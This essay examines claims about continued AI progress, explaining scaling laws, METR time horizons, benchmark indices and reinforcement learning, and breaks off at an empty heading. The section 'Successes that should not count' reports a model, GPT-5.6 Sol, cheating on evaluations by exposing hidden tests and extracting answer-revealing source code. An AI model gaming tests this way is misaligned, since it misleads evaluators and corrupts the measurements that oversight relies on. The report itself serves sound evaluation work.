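# The case for continued AI progress, its promised benefits and its existential risks

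## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, translating a contract or planning an experiment. Since the early 2020s most of the field's money has gone into large language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. Many of the people who build these models expect them to become far more capable. They expect great good to come of it, and they also think it could end in catastrophe. Their case consists of four claims:

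1. AI capabilities will keep growing, where a capability is something a system can do, as shown by its performance on defined tasks.
2. The growth will bring large benefits.
3. Some of the risks that come with it are existential, meaning that they threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.
4. Those risks need coordinated action by states.

### Which claims depend on which

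It is a mistake to accept or reject the four claims together, as people tend to do. Growth in capability raises both the benefits and the risks, because a model that is better at biology is more useful to both drug companies and terrorists. But greater capability doesn't guarantee either outcome. A new drug still has to pass its trials. A dangerous ability leads to disaster only if someone misuses it or the system shows misalignment (the pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend), and the safeguards then fail. So a person can, without contradiction, expect capabilities to grow for decades but bring only modest gains in productivity and nothing worse than ordinary accidents.

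The second and third claims do not depend entirely on the first, either. If AI capabilities stopped improving tomorrow, firms and hospitals would still need years to make full use of current models, and those models could still break into computer networks.

Someone who argues from the third claim to the fourth must also show that the harm crosses borders, that no state can prevent it alone, and that states could check whether others were keeping their word. The fourth claim can also be true without the third. For example, states coordinate on air safety even though plane crashes don't threaten human survival.

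Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, makes the whole case in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He bases his case for continued growth on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. If they hold for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His main example of a benefit is medicine, where he foresees more drug candidates, stronger effects and treatments for diseases that have none. On risk, he compares current models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if their makers are careless, and adds that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would align their safety rules, share chips among members and deny them to adversaries.

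The last two steps are more cautious than the bare claims. Amodei treats a threat to humanity as a possible future threat, and the regulation he wants now is meant to address a threat to public safety. A coalition that aims partly to outcompete other states also falls short of joint action by all states. In the autumn, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The last of that plan's three steps is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as this proves possible.

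Amodei has a commercial interest in being believed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race that Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors of a market worth $30 trillion. That is a good reason to check his premises against other people's evidence, but it does not make the premises false. Karpf also insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He is right, so every forecast of growth depends on what governments and companies choose to do.

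### Who holds each claim and who doubts it

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather lay off its human researchers than give it up. Naam (2026) replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than such forecasts imply, and improves more slowly. Naam accepts that capabilities will grow but disputes how fast. It has become hard to find anyone who denies that they will grow at all.

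Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), estimated that AI would add less than 1% to overall productivity in a decade. These claims concern different benefits, and both could be wrong. One difficulty for Amodei's timeline is that, by his own estimate in his June essay, a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators.

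Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects that if AI systems take over AI research very rapidly, the result would probably kill everyone. By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and expect AI to spread through society at the pace of earlier technologies.

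Amodei also holds the claim about joint action by states. Among those with power, the White House comes closest to doubting it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms to the technology companies in September as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Those terms concern domestic rules, however. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the administration with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the White House evidently sees some use in coordination.

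### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the model's output. Training has two main stages, and a further layer of software then applies the trained model to tasks.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gives "chocolate" a probability of 10%. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 2.30. If an adjustment to the parameters raises the probability to 20%, the penalty falls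 to 1.61. The average penalty over all the tokens is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and pretraining repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower it.

Learning to predict text can produce something resembling intelligence because text includes proofs, programs and laboratory reports, and a system cannot predict the next line of a proof very well without capturing something of how proofs work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, claims in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this one simple process.

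In the second stage, post-training, developers first show the model examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of steps found in high-scoring attempts more likely. This produces reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and use more compute per answer. The method works best when a computer can check the result, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a sum. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, connects this to the large gains in coding and mathematics. It also connects it to the weaker results in work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

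Post-training can have a large effect on a model's capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Finally, engineers can run the finished model as an agent. They wrap it in a program called a harness, which gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. A better harness can improve an agent's results without further training.

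Growth can therefore come from several sources, and a slowdown in one need not slow overall growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived during that period, so anyone who tracked only pretraining loss would have wrongly concluded that progress had stopped.

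### Basic terms, and three meanings of "sustained growth"

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. It stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the label moves to new models every few months.

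A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its speed is usually expressed as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *T* days grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*T* in *t* days, so small differences in *T* lead to large differences in growth over time. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over one year, those rates multiply the time horizon by about 3.6, 6.9 and 17. Over two years, a time horizon of one hour would grow to 13 hours at the slowest rate and almost 300 hours at the fastest.

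"Sustained growth" can mean growth that is steady, accelerating or slowing. Steady growth has a constant doubling time. When growth accelerates, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and when it slows, each takes longer. The table shows an invented example of each, all starting with a time horizon of one hour and a first doubling time of six months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before in the accelerating example, and 10% more in the slowing one.

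| Time elapsed | Slowing | Steady | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 hours | 4 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 2 years | 12 hours | 16 hours | 29 hours |
| 3 years | 31 hours | 64 hours | 415 hours |
| 4 years | 72 hours | 256 hours | about 40,000 hours |

After a year the three cases are almost indistinguishable. METR's range for a single strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which is far wider than the difference between 3.8 and 4.3 hours. After four years the three cases are far apart. The accelerating formula becomes infinite at exactly five years, which no real quantity does, so anyone who extrapolates such a curve has to say what will slow the growth and when.

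The first of the four claims requires only the weakest meaning, growth that continues. Predictions that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) will arrive within a few years require one of the two stronger meanings. Writers easily shift from one meaning to another.

There is some evidence that AI progress is accelerating. METR's doubling times are shorter when measured from later starting dates, though changing the set of tasks alone moved the figure since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz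 doubts this but concedes that the sample is small. Lifland and colleagues expect the acceleration to continue because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) sets out a sceptic's view of this mechanism.

### Where capabilities stand in December 2026

In *AI #197* (Zvi, 2026), an issue of his weekly survey, Zvi Mowshowitz lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and judges it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many respects. AI models write most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei, and have become good enough at breaking into computer systems to worry governments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's recent rate of progress was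 about twice what it had been, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Models' judgment remains weak. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam calculates that the task lengths benchmarks imply at an 80% success rate are 33 times those that OpenAI measures in its own work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

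### The questions to answer

Judging the four claims means working through ten questions. The first five concern growth, the next two concern benefits, and the last three concern risk and the response to it.

1. How can researchers measure capability, and what trend do the measurements support?
2. How much of the trend comes from more compute, how much from better algorithms and how much from data?
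3. Can chips, electricity, data and money keep growing fast enough to continue it?
4. Is AI already speeding up its own development, and could that acceleration sustain itself?
5. What forecast follows, and how well did earlier forecasts do?
6. How much will AI speed up science and medicine, once laboratory work and clinical trials have taken their time?
7. How much will it add to economic growth?
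8. Which of the risks, if any, could cause extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and by what steps?
9. How probable is such an outcome, and how should one weigh it against the benefits?
10. Could one state or a few companies deal with the risk alone, and if they could not, what joint action could states agree on and verify?

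## Measuring capability and fitting a trend

Researchers can't measure an AI system's capability directly. They have to pick tasks, score the system on them and decide what the scores stand for, and each choice affects how fast progress appears to be. The argument about AI progress draws mostly on single benchmarks, an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizon and tests of paid work.

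### Single benchmarks and the combined index

A single benchmark is the easiest measure to understand. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%.

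Models clearly became much better at such problems, but we can't tell from the two percentages whether they improved steadily. A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it tends to change slowly near both ends and quickly in the middle. If a model's underlying ability rose by the same amount every two months, its score might run 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. Someone who saw only the first or second half of that series would mistake steady progress for an acceleration or a slowdown, respectively. The benchmark is saturated near the top, so a successor to Astra could be twice as good by any other standard and still gain at most 2.4 points.

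The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale. It uses item-response theory, the statistical method that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

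σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The ECI uses whole benchmarks in place of questions.

An invented example, with every *a* equal to 1, shows how this links models that never took the same test. Suppose one model scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. The formula puts its ability 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is 3 units harder. An old model that scored 50% on the easy test has an ability equal to that test's difficulty. A new model that scores 88% on the hard test is 2 units above that test's difficulty, and therefore 5 units above the old model. Such comparisons work only if some models take both tests and researchers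 keep adding harder ones.

An ECI point has no meaning outside the index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks. On Epoch AI's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 about 13 months after GPT-5, a gain of roughly 15 points a year. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, so the others would gain perhaps 5 to 7 points a year.

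A single score also conceals what a model is good at. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. (Anthropic also computes an internal version of the ECI, but it includes different tests, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones.)

### How METR measures a time horizon

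METR's measure has a unit that anyone can understand, which is the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and comes with a program that scores the result. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt, becomes the length of the task. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to task length:

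ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's probability of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β. At 80% the left side is 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (α − 1.39)/β.

For example, METR originally measured GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.56 and an α of about 4.0. To raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, a user must give the agent tasks less than a fifth as long. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish figures for 99% because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. It expects horizons at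 higher reliability to grow at a similar rate.

People often misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents typically finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the agent with a skilled newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, which is a lower standard than an employee who knows it well. Each task must also form one piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

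### Testing for acceleration

METR's first plot, in March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR now estimates a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. This shorter estimate partly reflects the new tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, to 214 minutes. But the old tasks also showed a faster pace. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

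A line through a few recent points will nearly always differ in slope from a line through all of them, so a shorter doubling time alone doesn't show that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI designed a stricter test in April 2026, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, the index of mathematics questions, and an index from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models have five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date.

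Epoch AI then judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data only, compared its predictions with the models released over the next six months, added one more data point and repeated the process. This guards against overfitting. A more flexible curve will always fit past data better, but it may do so by fitting noise, and then it will predict badly. Epoch AI also tried four ways of choosing which models to include, and checked whether leaving out a single observation would change which curve predicted best.

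Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and a slope two to three times as steep. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such tight constraints. However, it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

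A pair of straight lines predicted best. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means a constant growth rate, so the result favours a single change of pace in 2024 over growth that keeps getting faster. It isn't conclusive, since several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well. It may also apply less widely than it seems to, because the three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, the kind of work that suits reinforcement learning best.

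### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose we want to know when a model will reach a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take this estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

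Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings, and multiplying that by the doubling time gives the wait. The table shows the wait for METR's original doubling time of seven months (about 212 days) and for its two more recent ones. It also shows the waits for both ends of the confidence interval.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Wait from 12 hours | Wait from 5.3 hours | Wait from 66 hours |
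|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 3.3 times | 26 months | 35 months | 9 months |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | 16 months | 21 months | 6 months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | 11 months | 15 months | 4 months |

Starting from 12 hours, the original rate of one doubling every 212 days leads to April 2028, and the rate since 2023, one every 131 days, leads to June 2027. At METR's current estimate of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, the first forecast would shrink from 26 months to 24. The starting point affects the date more than the choice of rate does. At 131 days per doubling, the uncertainty about Opus 4.6's time horizon in February moves the date by more than 15 months, while switching between the 212-day and 131-day rates moves it by 10.

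The required reliability affects the forecast date for month-long tasks just as much. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio also holds for later models, the 80% horizon will reach 167 hours, or about a month of work, roughly two and a half doublings after the 50% horizon does. That adds nearly 11 months with a 131-day doubling time and 17 months with a 212-day doubling time.

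### Too few long tasks, and uncertain human times

The starting point is so uncertain because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. METR (2026) already described its task set as nearly saturated in a February progress report. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. If a model passes almost everything, too few failures remain to show where its success rate drops to 50%. The first sign of this is a confidence interval that widens upwards, as it did for Opus 4.6. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, a change welcomed by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, according to Newsroom America.

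When tasks are scarce, a few results can also shift the whole fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR gave a horizon of 59 minutes even though it succeeded at almost 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours. It had failed every task of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the curve down for shorter tasks too. A reader can catch this by comparing the curve with the raw success rates.

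The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves changed much more. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and taking account of failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time is more stable because if every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the slope of the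 trend stays the same.

The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but lacks the data to test it. Those people's times would be shorter than a typical professional's, so METR would be underestimating the growth.

Nguyen and Fithian found a problem that could have the opposite effect. Using results from 26 models, they estimated how difficult each task is for AI and compared that with how long it takes a person. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had reached about an hour by March 2025, so the leading models passed through this easier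 range during the same period that produced the faster doubling times. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but their finding means that a doubling in 2024 and a doubling in 2026 may represent quite different amounts of progress.

### Successes that should not count

A model can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code that exposed the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

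METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours, which is due entirely to the scoring rule, equals about 20 months of progress. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgement is sensible, but because it relies on the trend, Sol's result can't also serve as independent evidence for the trend.

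None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting those attempts as successes rewards a skill no employer wants. Anyone comparing two models should at least check that the testers scored both by the same rule and looked equally hard for cheating.

### Tidy tests and paid work

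METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests the difference directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. At its launch the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, yet it failed at almost four in five of these paid projects. Still, progress on the index has been rapid, and a client would already find a 41% success rate useful if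 checking the work costs little.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar test at Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores of any model, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam argues that the gap is also widening. He used ECI scores to estimate that the best models had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

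These are serious discrepancies, but some of the 133-fold gap may come from Naam's method. The 26.7 hours is a conversion from another index, and it lies in the range where METR doesn't trust even its direct measurements. Four months is also a short period for judging a growth rate. His figures are much better evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what models do in ordinary work than that progress on such work is slow. METR compared different fields and found similar exponential trends at very different levels, which suggests that the growth rate may carry over to other work even when the number of hours does not.

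### What a fitted curve cannot show

A trend line summarises existing results. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a model's release date is not used to calculate its time horizon. The exponential appears only when someone plots the finished estimates against release dates, and nothing in the method explains why they follow that curve or requires future estimates to follow it.

METR has looked for signs of slowing and found none, but slowing growth looks much like steady growth at first. A time horizon that starts at 12 hours and eventually levels off at 1,000 hours would reach 46 hours after two doubling times, compared with 48 hours if growth never slowed. For the same reason, METR declines to fit a levelling-off curve to its data, because small changes in the early points would produce very different ceilings.

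We therefore can't tell from a good fit to past data whether growth will continue or is nearing a limit. We also need to know what produced the growth. For instance, *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about ten times a year and predicts a slower one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on compute. Whether that prediction is right depends on how much developers spend and what they gain from it, and METR's plot shows neither.

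## Explaining the trend by computation, algorithms and data

AI capabilities have grown through larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer, and better algorithms and data, which achieve more with the same amount of compute. Each has costs and limits, and anyone who extends the overall trend assumes that together they will keep improving capabilities as much as they have so far.

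### Scaling laws for pretraining

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The pretraining loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute. When only one of these limited the model, loss was proportional to parameters to the power −0.076, tokens to the power −0.095, or compute to the power −0.050. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the researchers.

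These curves head towards zero loss, which is impossible because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, allowed for this. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Together they make up the reducible loss. The other symbols are constants:

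| Constant | Meaning | 2022 value | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | Loss that even a perfect predictor would have | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | Scale of the size term | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | How fast the size term shrinks | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| *B* | Scale of the data term | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | How fast the data term shrinks | 0.28 | 0.366 |

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants using 240 of the original data points, which they recovered from the colours of a published graph. They found that the 2022 constants fitted these points badly. The original team's software had stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the team's lead authors confirmed, and rounding the exponents made the fit worse. The correction lowers the formula's recommended training data for a large model from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which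 agrees with the original team's other two methods.

The formula can be applied to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the 2022 constants, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, for a total loss of 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so ten times the compute is enough for √10, or about 3.16, times as many parameters and √10 times as many tokens. The size term then falls to 0.056 and the data term to 0.118, which reduces the reducible loss by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175. With the 2024 constants, it falls by 34%.

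Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so each removes a smaller amount than the last. With the 2022 constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, and halving it again takes about 8,000 times the original compute. To remove the same percentage every year, developers have to multiply their compute by the same factor every year. If they added the same number of chips each year instead, progress would slow. So the trend depends heavily on the supply of chips, power and money.

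Neither of these laws is still a practical guide. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this mistake partly to the small models in the earlier experiments and partly to a training schedule that didn't suit shorter runs. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute budget.

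The advice from 2022 is out of date for a different reason. It minimises the cost of training, but companies also pay to run their models, and a small model is cheaper to run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model that uses about 35 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, or more than 850 per parameter. The company still fits curves of the same general form to its own models, though with different constants, and uses them to decide which changes to adopt.

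### Reinforcement learning

The pretraining laws don't cover reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a similar law. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computation.) They measured the share of new problems that a model solved, which can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

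*R* = *R*₀ + (*K* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*M*/*C*)^*s*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *R* is the rate after using compute *C*, and *K* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute needed to achieve half the possible gain, and *s* is the steepness of the curve. If *s* is 1, using ten times *M* achieves 91% of the possible gain and using a hundred times *M* achieves 99%, so the last tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. In one test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

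The ceiling depends on the model and the training method. Using more precise numbers in one sensitive part of the calculation raised it from 52% to 61%, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. A developer can therefore conclude from a flattening curve that a particular combination of model, method and problems is nearly exhausted, but not that reinforcement learning itself is. Microsoft AI found that its model kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of compute over thousands of training steps, which matches the middle of an S-curve.

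A more basic worry is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) tested this by comparing how often models succeeded on a single attempt with how often they succeeded at least once in 1,024 attempts. In the most common pattern, especially in mathematics, training raised the first rate and lowered the second, so the model became more reliable on a narrower range of problems. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, one trained model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 attempts.

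Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to prove that the original model could never have used it. The BoxNet results are better evidence that training can extend what a model solves in practice. Gains don't reliably carry over to other subjects. After two models from different developers were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

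Developers increased the compute used for reasoning training quickly because they started from so little. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI pointed out that such growth has to slow once reasoning training takes up much of the total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord supposes that reinforcement learning at first uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning then raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached an equal split by July 2025. Ord concluded that October that the leading companies might get one more tenfold increase that adds little to the total.

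This reasoning supports the prediction in *METR Time Horizons* that progress will slow once reinforcement learning becomes a sizable expense. No general slowdown is visible yet, since the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about as fast in the year after GPT-5 as in the year before. Ord's arithmetic could still be right, because pretraining also began to improve faster in early 2026, at least on OpenAI's own code, and may have offset slower gains from reinforcement learning. Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute between the two, so outsiders can't separate their effects.

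### More compute for each answer

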